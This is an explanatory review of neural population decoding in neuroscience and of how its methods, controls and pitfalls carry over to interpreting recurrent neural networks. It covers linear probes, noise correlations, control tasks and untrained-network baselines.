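# Neural population decoding as a template for interpreting recurrent neural networks

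## Neural populations, recurrent networks and decoders

Neural population decoding estimates a variable, such as the direction of a movement or the identity of a seen object, from the joint activity of many neurons. Neuroscientists developed it to study brains, where they can record cells' activity but don't know what it represents. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have a similar problem, because they can read every number inside a network without knowing what the numbers represent. Many now use the same analyses. The parallel is closest for recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward between steps.

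### Population activity

Suppose an experimenter records three neurons and counts 12, 3 and 30 spikes (the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal) in a short interval. These counts are the coordinates of a point, (12, 3, 30), in a space with one axis per neuron. The point is the population activity, which is the activity of all the recorded neurons at one moment, treated as one vector. If the next interval gives (10, 9, 24), the point has moved, and over a whole trial it traces a path. With 300 neurons, the space has 300 axes and can't be drawn, but distances, angles and projections work as they do in three dimensions. This moving vector is the central object of *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026), a review of these methods.

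Researchers look beyond single cells because many neurons outside the early sensory areas respond to several things at once. For example, one neuron might have activity s + c and another s − c, where s is the strength of a stimulus and c reflects the animal's choice. Neither neuron alone reveals s, because a change in c can have the same effect on its activity as a change in s. But adding the two activities gives 2s, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2c, so the pair together determines both variables.

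### Recurrent networks and their gates

The elements of an artificial network are its units, and each has an activity that is just a number. A recurrent network updates them by the rule

h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)).

Here x(t) is the input at step t, for instance a word, and h(t) is the hidden state, the vector of unit activities that the network passes on to the next step. The function f is the same at every step. In the simplest version the network multiplies the input and the old hidden state by two matrices of learned weights, adds the results and a constant, and squashes each sum into the range from −1 to 1:

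h(t) = tanh(W x(t) + U h(t−1) + b).

This rule recomputes every unit at every step. Information from fifty steps ago survives only if the weights preserve it through all fifty updates, which is hard to learn. Gates make this easier. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and the previous state and uses as a multiplier.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has two gates for each unit. The update gate z sets the proportion of the old activity that stays, and the rest comes from a newly computed candidate value:

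new activity = z × old activity + (1 − z) × candidate.

If a unit's old activity is 0.8 and its candidate activity is −0.2, then z = 0.9 gives a new activity of 0.70, close to the old value, and z = 0.1 gives −0.10, close to the candidate. The other gate, the reset gate, sets how much of the old hidden state enters the candidate.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps a second vector, the cell state, alongside the hidden state. A forget gate scales down the old cell content, an input gate scales what the network adds to it, and an output gate sets how much of the cell shows in the hidden state. The network passes both vectors to the next time step, so an analysis of the hidden state alone can miss cell content that the output gate keeps out of it.

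### Decoders, test data and chance

A decoder is a model trained to predict a variable from population activity. Machine learning researchers usually call it a probe or diagnostic classifier. The simplest kind is the linear readout, which multiplies each neuron's or unit's activity by a weight and adds up the products. If the variable has two values, the readout then compares the total with a threshold. The sum that recovered s above is a linear readout with both weights equal to 1.

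Training a decoder requires examples that pair an activity vector with the known value of the variable. The researcher fits the weights on some examples, the training data, and measures accuracy on held-out examples, the test data. The held-out examples are necessary because a linear readout with more weights than training examples can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. High accuracy on the training data is therefore not evidence that the activity carries information about the variable.

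Test accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, usually the chance level, which is the score of a guess that ignores the activity. For eight equally common categories, the chance level is 12.5%. If nine trials in ten have the same answer, a decoder that always gives that answer scores 90%, so the baseline is 90%.

### Decoding brains

The best-known early case comes from the motor cortex. Many neurons there fire fastest when the arm moves in one particular direction, the cell's preferred direction, and their firing falls off roughly as the cosine of the angle between that direction and the actual movement. The tuning is so broad that one cell's rate fits a whole range of movements. Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets*, described a code by which a population of 475 such cells could determine the direction uniquely.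 Each cell contributes an arrow along its preferred direction. The arrow's length is the cell's firing rate d minus a baseline b, and the arrow flips round when the rate drops below baseline. The sum of the arrows is the population vector:

P = Σ (dᵢ − bᵢ) Cᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the preferred direction of cell i.

Four idealised cells in a plane can illustrate the population vector method. They prefer right, up, left and down, and each changes its rate by at most 10 spikes per second. For a movement 30 degrees above rightward, the changes are +8.7, +5, −8.7 and −5. A negative change reverses a cell's arrow, so the left-preferring cell's arrow points right. The arrows add up to 17.3 rightward and 10 upward, which gives the correct direction of 30 degrees. Adding a second cell that prefers right makes the total 26 rightward and 10 upward and changes the estimate to 21 degrees, because the method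 needs preferred directions that are spread fairly evenly.

Real cells are noisier than this. In the original three-dimensional analysis of 1986, with 224 cells, the population vector missed the true direction by about 16 degrees on average. In related recordings, a monkey had to hold still for up to three seconds before reaching, and the vector already pointed towards the coming movement during the wait.

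The population vector is a linear readout whose weights each come from a single cell's tuning. A trained decoder sets all the weights together to reduce its errors, and can give less weight to an over-represented direction. Brain imaging moved towards trained decoders in the early 2000s. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygenation in voxels, blocks of tissue a few millimetres across, so the space has one axis per voxel and each axis combines many neurons. In 2001 Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, scanned six people while they looked at faces, houses, chairs and five other kinds of picture, and split each person's data into even and odd runs. A comparison counted as correct if, for example, the even-run pattern for chairs correlated better with the odd-run pattern for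 chairs than with the one for shoes. Across all pairs of categories, 96% of comparisons were correct, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell only to 94% when the researchers left out the voxels that responded most to either category in a pair, so the weaker responses carried information too.

That comparison of patterns used no trained classifier. Cox and Savoy (2003), in *Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) "brain reading"*, trained classifiers on some of each person's trials and used them to distinguish ten kinds of picture from about 20 seconds of new data. The classifiers worked equally well on scans from a session more than a week later.

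Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, decoded a finer feature, the orientation of a striped pattern. The columns of cells that prefer one orientation are much narrower than a voxel, so a single voxel has at best a weak orientation bias. A linear decoder that pooled 400 voxels from early visual cortex could still identify which of eight orientations a person was seeing, with root-mean-square errors of 18 to 31 degrees in the four subjects. Random guessing among the eight would give an error of about 53 degrees, since orientations repeat every 180 degrees and a guess can be off by at most 90. Kamitani and Tong then showed people two overlapping patterns and asked them to attend to one. The decoder, trained only on single patterns, identified the attended one almost 80% of the time, against a chance level of 50%. The image was the same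 whichever pattern people attended to, so the difference in brain activity had to come from the viewer.

*Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* (Hung, Kreiman and colleagues, 2005) applied linear classifiers to spikes recorded from a late stage of the monkey visual system while the animals viewed 77 objects in eight categories. Using 256 recording sites, the classifiers identified the category of a single presentation with 94% accuracy and the individual object with 72%, where chance is 1.3%. Spikes from a single 12.5-millisecond window were enough to identify the category with 70% accuracy. When the classifiers were trained on objects at one size and position and tested on shifted or rescaled ones, accuracy fell by less than 10%. However, the experimenters recorded the sites one after another and combined them as if they were independent, so the resulting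 vectors do not show the activity of one brain at one instant. Hung and colleagues did not claim that the brain uses their decoder, but they argued that a downstream neuron could do the same thing, since it requires only a weighted sum of spikes.

### Decoding artificial networks

Several groups applied classifiers of this sort to artificial networks at about the same time in 2016, an idea that *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces to neuroscience. Alain and Bengio found that object classes become easier to separate linearly in deeper layers of image-recognition networks, Adi and colleagues tested vectors that represent whole sentences, and Gelderloos and Chrupała studied a recurrent model. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema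 (2017) used the method to follow a variable through every step of a sequence, which made it a test of how a recurrent network computes.

Their networks read arithmetic expressions with nested brackets, one symbol at a time, and had to give the answer at the end. The best GRU, with only 15 units, did this well even for expressions longer than any in its training. Hupkes and colleagues wrote down two procedures that could produce such answers. The recursive procedure works out each bracket separately and stores the unfinished results. The cumulative procedure keeps one running total and remembers whether the next number counts as plus or minus. The two require different contents in memory, as the expression (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) illustrates:

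| After reading | Cumulative: running total | Recursive: value in the current bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | −1 |
| 7 | −1 | 6 |
| the final brackets | −1 | −1 |

They trained one linear decoder to predict the running total from the hidden state at each step, and another to predict the recursive values. On expressions with nine numbers, the first decoder's predictions correlated with their targets at 0.95 and the second's at 0.52. A further decoder identified whether the network was in plus or minus mode. Its accuracy was 93% for expressions with nine numbers and almost perfect for those with up to five.

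Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the GRU roughly follows the cumulative procedure. The evidence favours it over the recursive one, but the fit was poor for expressions whose brackets are concentrated on the right, which the cumulative procedure should handle easily, and the decoded total changed smoothly where the procedure would jump. The network's training also bears on this evidence, because its output layer was linear and had to produce the correct answer for expressions of many lengths. If only closing brackets followed a given point in an expression, the answer would be the running total at that point. Training therefore pushed the network towards a hidden state from which a weighted sum gives something close to that total, however the network computes it.

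### Borrowing and parallel invention

Neuroscience papers on decoding explicitly acknowledge the work they build on. Kamitani and Tong credit the theory of population coding and earlier fMRI work, and Hung and colleagues refer to classifiers in then recent studies of the motor system. The classifiers had come from machine learning (Kamitani and Tong used a support vector machine, a standard algorithm for finding a boundary between classes), so neuroscience was the first of the two fields to borrow from the other.

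Decoding moved from brains to artificial networks early on through researchers who worked on both. In slides titled *Latency, duration and codes for objects in inferior temporal cortex*, Kreiman, Hung and colleagues showed the monkey results beside a readout of objects from the units of a computer model of the visual system. They credited the readout to *A Theory of Object Recognition* (Serre, Kouh and colleagues, 2005), which shares two co-authors with the monkey study. This was about a decade before the 2016 papers, though the model was feedforward and had no memory. More recently, *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) traces representation engineering, which locates and edits concepts in a model's internal activity, to a view in neuroscience that explains cognition through the activity of populations of neurons.

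Diagnostic classifiers look more like an independent invention. Hupkes and colleagues present the method as their own, note its similarity to the work of Adi and colleagues and of Gelderloos and Chrupała, and cite no study that decodes a brain. The missing citation is weak evidence, since the idea may already have been circulating. But Hupkes and colleagues also chose a linear decoder, as Kamitani and Tong had, and for much the same reason. Kamitani and Tong warned that a flexible nonlinear decoder could compute orientation by itself from raw pixel values. Hupkes and colleagues reasoned that a linear decoder should read information out and leave the complex computation to the network.

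### Why recurrent networks

A feedforward network computes its output from the current input and retains no activity to decode once that input is gone. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, can access stored activity for earlier words, so it doesn't need to hold all the information about them in a single vector. A recurrent network can carry information about earlier inputs only in its current state. This makes it similar to an animal in a memory experiment, which sees or feels a cue, waits through a delay without it, and then has to respond.

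The delay makes decoding informative in both systems. During the delay, the input is the same whichever cue came before, so if a decoder can tell the cues apart, the system must have kept information about them. The arithmetic network allows the same inference without a delay. The input at the word "three" is the same in every expression, so a decoded total of 6 must reflect earlier words.

Bayones and colleagues describe memory tasks in which information persists while the way single neurons encode it changes over time. They treat recurrent networks as a way to test hypotheses about how connections between neurons could produce such dynamics.

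## Fitting a linear decoder and interpreting its accuracy

The data for a linear decoder form a table with one row per trial and one column per neuron or unit. Each row records the population activity on that trial and has a label giving the value of the variable to be decoded. For a recurrent network, a row is the hidden state at a chosen step of one input sequence.

### The fitting procedure

*Beyond the brain-computer interface* (Loriette, Amengual and Ben Hamed, 2022) describes a third set of rows besides the training and test data, the validation data, which researchers use to choose any adjustable settings. When trials are scarce, researchers use cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, repeat until each part has been the test set once, and average the five scores.

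The main setting is usually the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The fit minimises

error on the training rows + λ × (sum of squared weights).

The penalty makes it harder for a decoder with many weights to fit random labels, but a very large λ pushes all the weights towards zero and loses the signal too. Another common penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, sets many of them to exactly zero. Picking the λ with the best test score would inflate that score, so we use the separate validation rows to choose λ.

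Small data sets also favour simple decoders. Loriette and colleagues point out that deep networks overfit when examples are few, and that trials of attention or memory tasks are slow to collect. This reason mostly doesn't apply to an artificial network, because researchers can run it on as many sequences as they can generate.

The difference between the test rows and the training rows matters as much as the score. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, imagine a decoder that distinguishes one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog. It should succeed on new trials with the same two photographs, even using activity from the retina, because the images differ. Adding more photographs doesn't help if the same ones appear in training and test. Showing that a brain region separates cats from dogs requires testing the decoder on animals that were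 not in the training set.

### The best linear weights

Suppose there are two equally common classes, and let Δ be the difference between their mean activity vectors. Within each class, activity scatters around the mean with the same Gaussian distribution, whose covariance matrix is K. The diagonal of K holds each neuron's variance and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs. A linear readout with weights w turns an activity vector x into a single number, w·x. The class means of this number differ by w·Δ, and its variance within a class is w·Kw, so the squared separation of the classes, in units of the noise, is

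d′² = (w·Δ)² / (w·Kw).

Multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves d′² unchanged, so only their direction matters. At the maximum the derivative with respect to w is zero, which requires Kw to be proportional to Δ. The best weights are therefore

w = K⁻¹Δ, with separation d′² = Δ·K⁻¹Δ.

Linear discriminant analysis uses this formula, with Δ and K estimated from the training rows. With the threshold midway between the class means, the accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Under these assumptions, no nonlinear decoder can be more accurate.

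Take two neurons that both fire more for the second class, so that Δ = (1, 1). Each has variance 1, and their noise has correlation c. Then K⁻¹Δ = (1, 1)/(1 + c), and

d′² = 2/(1 + c).

| Noise correlation c | d′² | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4 | 84% |
| 0 | 2 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 72% |

One of these neurons alone would give 69% accuracy. The readout adds the two activities, which doubles the difference between the classes, while the variance of the sum is 2 + 2c. The two errors tend to have the same sign and add up when c is positive, and they partly cancel when c is negative.

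If the second neuron fires less for the second class, Δ is (1, −1), the readout subtracts one activity from the other, and d′² becomes 2/(1 − c). The positive correlation now gives 84% accuracy and the negative one 72%. In *Neural correlations, population coding and computation* (2006), Averbeck, Latham and Pouget described this as a general feature of pairs. Noise correlation reduces information when it has the same sign as the correlation between the neurons' mean responses, and increases it when the signs differ. In recordings of real pairs, the change in information had usually been below 10%.

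### Correlated noise in large populations

Small effects in pairs can still become large in populations. If N neurons each have a d′² of 1 on their own, all respond in the same direction, and every pair has noise correlation c, then

d′² = N/(1 + (N − 1)c),

which levels off at 1/c. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021), in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, work this out for c = 0.1, a typical value in the retina and cortex. A hundred neurons then give about 9 instead of the 100 they would give with independent noise, and a thousand give about 10 instead of 1,000.

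That ceiling depends on the neurons all having the same signal. If half of them fire more for the second class and half fire less, the readout subtracts one half from the other, the shared fluctuation drops out, and d′² is N/(1 − c). For the same hundred neurons this is 111, slightly more than with independent noise. A true ceiling needs noise that no choice of weights can remove without also removing the signal, meaning noise that shifts the population along Δ itself. Theorists call it differential correlation. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, give its effect. In the notation used here, if d₀² is the separation without it and each trial adds a random multiple of Δ with variance ε, then

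d′² = d₀²/(1 + ε d₀²),

which can never exceed 1/ε. With ε = 0.04 the ceiling is 25. A population with d₀² = 100 reaches 20, and one with d₀² = 1,000 reaches only 24.4.

*Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* (2018) gives a good reason to expect such noise in the cortex. Cortical neurons get their input from a smaller population and inherit its errors, which look exactly like changes in the stimulus. Averbeck and colleagues conclude that information must level off as more neurons are added, since no later stage can hold more than the eye or ear extracted. They leave open how many neurons it takes to reach that limit, and whether the limit is well below the information in the input.

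Recordings from the mouse primary visual cortex (V1) have given conflicting answers. In *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021) recorded 273 to 386 neurons at once while mice watched moving stripes, and measured how well a linear decoder could distinguish directions such as 135 and 180 degrees. Each added neuron contributed less information than the one before. When they shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which destroys noise correlations but keeps each cell's responses, information grew linearly with the number of neurons. Using a saturating curve, they predicted that tens of thousands of neurons, a small part of V1, would hold 95% of the information.

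Moosavi and colleagues analysed 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice shown stripes whose orientations differed by at most four degrees. They also found redundancy, but no upper limit on the information. In one mouse, doubling the number of neurons multiplies the information by about 1.4, however large the population already is. They attribute this to enough of the signal lying along directions in which the noise is weak. They also show that a saturating curve can fit a limited recording well even if the information never saturates, which weakens the earlier prediction of saturation. Their conclusion is also an extrapolation, based on power laws fitted to the recorded cells, and their theory leaves out the limit set by the retina. The larger recordings make theirs the better-supported account of V1, at least for fine differences in orientation.

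Hung and colleagues recorded their sites separately, so their data lack noise correlations, just as shuffled data do, and the accuracies they reported could be higher or lower than a simultaneous recording would give. Accuracy is also insensitive to improvements near the top of the scale. Raising d′ from 4 to 6 more than doubles d′² but raises accuracy only from 97.7% to 99.9%. For this reason, Kafashan and colleagues tracked a measure of information closely related to d′².

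### Networks without noise

A recurrent network that runs without added randomness always produces the same hidden state for the same input sequence, so the spread within a class comes from input features other than the decoded variable. For example, if the variable is whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the other words change the hidden state within each class. What neuroscientists call noise may partly be variation of this kind. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke define noise as variation across repeats of one stimulus, and note that other activity in a deterministic system could produce it. *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells* (2019) reports that variation in irrelevant features of a stimulus can induce correlations that outweigh the ordinary noise correlations.

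The formulas for w and d′² still apply, but K is now the covariance across inputs that share a label. The two neurons from the introduction, with activities "stimulus plus choice" and "stimulus minus choice", are an extreme case. For a decoder of the stimulus, variation in the choice acts as noise with correlation −1. As c approaches −1, 2/(1 + c) grows without limit, which is consistent with the sum of the two activities recovering the stimulus exactly.

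Some decoding practices from neuroscience need to change, though. Testing on repeats of the training inputs is pointless, because the test vectors would be identical to the training vectors. K also depends on the researcher's choice of sentences, so a new data set can change both the best weights and the accuracy. Finally, the spread may not be Gaussian. If the other inputs fall into a few types, each class may consist of separate clusters, in which case Φ(d′/2) no longer gives the accuracy.

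A linear decoder's errors are easier to interpret in a recurrent neural network than in a brain. When a decoder of brain activity is 80% accurate, Kriegeskorte and Douglas caution that it is hard to tell whether the mistakes arise because the classes overlap in the code or because of measurement noise and unrecorded neurons. In a network, the researcher can read every unit without measurement error. With enough training examples, the remaining mistakes of a well-fitted linear decoder therefore reflect the arrangement of the hidden states.

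High decoding accuracy warrants more suspicion in a noiseless recurrent network than in a brain. If a variable shifts one unit's activity by only 0.001 and nothing else affects that unit, a decoder with a large enough weight on the unit can read out the variable perfectly. In a cortical recording, noise would hide such a small shift. The penalty λ therefore has a second role in noiseless networks, which is to limit how much the decoder can amplify tiny differences. Testing whether the network itself responds to those differences requires interventions.

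### Weights and activation patterns

It is tempting to read the fitted weights as a map of where the information is. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show with two measurement channels why this fails. Let

x₁ = signal + noise, x₂ = noise,

with the same noise in both. The weights (1, −1) recover the signal perfectly. The second channel has as large a weight as the first and contains no signal at all.

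The uninformative channel can even have the larger weight. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means are 1.5 and −1.5 on the first channel and zero on the second. The noise variances are 1.02 and 0.15, with covariance −0.30. The formula K⁻¹Δ gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The first channel alone correlates with the class label at 0.83, the second at about zero, and the weighted sum at 0.92. Because untuned neurons can improve decoding in the same way, Kafashan and colleagues kept neurons with no appreciable tuning, about a third of their sample, in the analysis.

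A decoder can also give a weight of zero to a voxel that carries signal. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that if two voxels carry the same signal, a penalty on absolute weights may keep one, chosen more or less arbitrarily, and give the other a weight of zero.

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to convert the weights into an activation pattern, which shows how strongly each channel varies with the decoder's output. For one decoded variable the pattern is proportional to

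a = K_total w,

where K_total is the covariance of all the data, with both classes together. In the first example, suppose that signal and noise are independent with variance 1. Then K_total has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying by (1, −1) gives a = (1, 0). The pattern correctly assigns the signal to the first channel only. It comes at no cost in accuracy, because the decoder keeps its original weights.

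The pattern is less informative than it may appear. With an ordinary least-squares decoder, it reduces to the covariance of each channel with the label, which a researcher could compute one channel at a time without a decoder. Any errors in the fit also affect it. But the distinction between patterns and weights matters for networks, because what Haufe and colleagues call noise includes every signal other than the one under study. A unit with a large weight may represent an entirely different variable that the decoder subtracts. Ranking units by their pattern values a is therefore a better way to find those that carry a variable than ranking them by their weights w.

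### The downstream-neuron argument

Researchers often prefer linear decoders because a downstream neuron could compute the same weighted sum, as Hung and colleagues point out about their own decoder. Kriegeskorte and Douglas add that the neuron must receive input from enough of the population. Neuroscientists sometimes call information that can be read out this way "explicit". The standard contrast is the retina, which has all the information needed to tell cats from dogs, but in a form that no single weighted sum can extract.

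A linear decoder closely matches how a simple tanh network uses its hidden state. The term U h(t−1) in the update rule gives each unit a weighted sum of the previous hidden state, so a single unit with the right weights could receive a linearly decodable variable as input at the next step. Many networks also apply a linear output layer to the hidden state.

Ivanova and colleagues object that the assumption often fails. Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, perform many nonlinear computations, so a real neuron may extract more than a weighted sum can. Most transformations between the layers of artificial networks are also nonlinear. For example, suppose two units in a GRU have activities a and b, each either 1 or −1. Thresholding a weighted sum of a and b cannot separate the cases where they are equal from those where they differ, but a GRU can do so in one update.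 If the first unit's candidate is close to −a, and its update gate is close to 1 when b = 1 and close to 0 when b = −1, then the update keeps a when b = 1 and replaces it with −a when b = −1. The new activity is close to a × b, which is 1 exactly when the two are equal. A linear decoder applied to a and b would miss this information, even though the network could use it after one update. Such failures also occur in trained GRUs.

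A linear decoder's accuracy can also overestimate what a downstream neuron could read out. The experimenter fits the weights using the correct labels and, in effect, knowledge of K, which a neuron would have to learn. For two neurons with Δ = (1, 0), variances of 1 and a noise correlation of 0.5, the best weights are proportional to (1, −0.5) and give 72% accuracy. A downstream cell that ignored the correlation would use only the first neuron and reach 69%. In most recordings of pairs that Averbeck and colleagues review, ignoring correlations lost at most about a tenth of the information, although in their model the loss grows with population size.

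The argument therefore supports the claim that a simple mechanism could read out the variable, but it does not show that any mechanism does. If a linear decoder fails, that is weak evidence that the variable is absent, especially in a network with gates.

### Encoders and the permitted complexity of a decoder

Unlike a decoder, an encoder predicts the activity of each neuron or unit from the variables. The two can perform very differently on the same data. If a variable accounts for 1% of the variance of a hidden state and a readout can cancel the other 99%, the decoder is perfect, but an encoder built on that variable explains only 1% of the variance.

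Kriegeskorte and Douglas add that in a sensory system the encoder runs in the causal direction, from stimulus to response, so it can serve as a model of what the brain computes. A decoder that infers the stimulus from the response runs against the causal direction and can't serve as such a model, although a decoder that predicts behaviour from activity does run in the causal direction. In an artificial network, the update rule is already a complete causal model, and an encoder is useful as a shorter description using variables a person can understand.

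A successful encoder does not establish that its variables are the right ones. With unrestricted weights, an encoder that uses stimulus and choice predicts exactly as well as one that uses their sum and difference, because each pair is a linear mixture of the other. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use the term "feature fallacy" for crediting the particular set of variables the researcher chose. They also warn against treating one model's better-than-chance score as support for that model, and recommend comparing several. Hupkes and colleagues used decoders to compare two procedures for the arithmetic network. Encoders would also have measured how much of the hidden state each procedure's variables account for.

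Ivanova and colleagues argue that the research goal should determine both the direction of the model and how complex it may be:

| Goal | Direction | Permitted complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a variable is predictable at all | Decoder | Unlimited |
| Compare two sets of variables | Preferably encoder | Unlimited, unless theory restricts it |
| Find targets for an intervention | Either | No restriction from theory |
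| Find out whether later stages could easily use a variable | Decoder | Only what those stages can compute |
| Describe how activity is organised | Either | Set by the hypothesis; simple forms are the most informative |

A decoder of unlimited complexity can recover variables that the network hasn't computed. In a chain of processing stages where each stage's only input is the output of the one before, a variable that is decodable at a late stage is also decodable at every earlier one, given a powerful enough decoder. Neuroscientists call it "decoding from the retina" when someone mistakenly credits an early stage with computing such a variable. In a recurrent network, the stages are successive time steps. As long as new inputs are unrelated to earlier ones, a hidden state can't contain more information about the past than the previous hidden state did (for an LSTM, the hidden state and cell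 state together). An unlimited decoder could therefore recover the answer to an arithmetic expression from any record of its symbols, even if the network had done no arithmetic. Powerful decoders can also memorise arbitrary labels, which is one reason to use control tasks.

When the question is whether the next stage can easily use a variable, Ivanova and colleagues ask researchers to justify the restriction on their decoder by what that stage can compute, instead of choosing a linear decoder by default. For a GRU, this could mean a decoder that includes one multiplication by a gate. They also mention an approach that drops the fixed limit and uses the description length of the mapping from activity to variable as a graded measure of how hard the variable is to extract.

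## Controls against false findings

A decoder can predict a variable from a network's activity even though the network has learned nothing about that variable. This can happen for several reasons, and each calls for its own control:

| Why the decoder succeeds | Control |
|---|---|
| Luck, often after many tests | Shuffle the labels and correct for the number of tests |
| The decoder memorises a label for each input | Give it a task with random labels |
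| The input already contains the variable | Fit the same decoder to the raw input |
| Random connections already store and mix inputs | Fit the same decoder to the same architecture with random weights |

### Shuffled labels and the dead salmon

Shuffling the labels among trials breaks any link between the activity and the variable. The researcher then fits and tests the decoder again, and repeats this B times to see how well it can do by luck. The p-value is

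p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (B + 1).

With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. If every step of a sequence has the same label, the shuffle should reassign labels to whole sequences. Neighbouring hidden states resemble each other, so a decoder can predict the label by recognising the sequence. Shuffling the labels of single steps would remove that advantage from the shuffled baseline only.

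False positives become more likely when researchers run many tests. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion the people were feeling. They compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, the difference was significant in 16 of 8,064 voxels, some of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight at that threshold.

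No voxel remained significant after Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. They tried two kinds of correction, one that limits the probability of any false positive and one that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. In a later journal article, they found that 74% of the fMRI studies in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* had made such a correction, compared with 21% of those at one conference poster session.

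Running many tests can also produce false findings in an artificial network. Testing 500 units at each of 50 time steps takes 25,000 tests, and a threshold of 0.001 then yields about 25 false positives. Fitting one decoder to the whole population is a single test, but the problem returns if the researcher tries many layers, time steps and settings and reports the best result.

### Random-label control tasks

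A decoder can also do well on held-out data by memorising. Words recur in text, so a decoder that can identify the current word from the hidden state can look up that word's label from training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a decoder could achieve this way. They studied ELMo, a language model with two layers of LSTMs that read text in both directions, and decoded each word's part of speech from the first layer.

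For the control task, they drew a random part of speech for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might count as a verb in every sentence. These labels have no linguistic basis, so a decoder can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

This is a different quantity from the mixed selectivity of neurons, despite the name.

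| Decoder | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear decoder gained a tenth of a point on the real task and could memorise almost any labelling. The most popular way to restrain such decoders was dropout, which randomly silences units during training, but it left the decoder's selectivity at 4.1. The decoder also often labelled singular names that end in -s, such as "Systems" in a company's name, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it made this mistake because it combined separate cues for "plural" and "name" instead of reading out a category that ELMo had formed.

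Low selectivity shows that a decoder could have memorised the real labels, not that it did. Researchers still use selectivity as a safeguard. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether a nonlinear decoder could recover the answers to 12 tasks from the activity of six language models. It counted answers as decodable only if the decoder reached both a minimum accuracy and a minimum selectivity. Without the selectivity requirement, the study would have wrongly counted the answers to an object-colour task as decodable in all six models.

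For a variable that a recurrent network has to remember, the control task should assign random labels to combinations of recent words, not just to the current word, because the decoder might memorise labels for those combinations.

### Decoders fitted to the raw input

If a decoder does as well on the input as on the hidden state, its success is not evidence that the network computed anything. For a recurrent network, this comparison needs two input decoders. One fitted to the current input shows whether the variable requires memory, and one fitted to a window of recent inputs shows whether it requires more than storing those inputs. Studies of agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, compare decoders fitted to the agent's hidden state with decoders fitted to the board it observes.

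A linear decoder of the raw input can still make the baseline too low. Let two inputs a and b each be 1 or −1. No weighted sum of them reveals whether they are equal, as the GRU example above showed. But take a unit whose weights happen to give it the activity tanh(a + b + 1). For these four input pairs, that activity is exactly a weighted sum that includes the product, with rounded weights:

tanh(a + b + 1) = 0.44 + 0.44a + 0.44b − 0.32ab.

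If other units carry a and b, a linear decoder can subtract them from the unit's output and recover the product ab, which is 1 when the inputs are equal. Almost any random weights work, provided the unit is nonlinear and has a constant term. An untrained network can therefore have a variable that is linearly decodable from its hidden state but not from its input.

### What an untrained recurrent network remembers

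Recurrent connections add memory to this random mixing. Consider two units that receive the same input x, which is 0 or 1 at each step, and have recurrent weights of 0.5 and −0.5:

h₁(t) = x(t) + 0.5 h₁(t−1), h₂(t) = x(t) − 0.5 h₂(t−1).

Subtracting the second activity from the first gives

h₁(t) − h₂(t) = x(t−1) + 0.25 x(t−3) + 0.0625 x(t−5) + …

The terms after x(t−1) add up to at most one third, so the difference is at least 1 if the previous input was 1 and at most one third if it was 0. A threshold of two thirds therefore decodes the previous input perfectly, even though nobody chose the recurrent weights for that purpose. Adding units with different recurrent weights makes earlier inputs decodable too, although the trace of each input fades with time.

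In reservoir computing, researchers leave a large recurrent network, the reservoir, with fixed random connections and train only a readout of its activity. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* (Enel, Procyk and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to independent work in cognitive neuroscience, computational neuroscience and machine learning. A researcher who fits a linear decoder to an untrained recurrent network is doing the same thing, and so should expect high accuracy.

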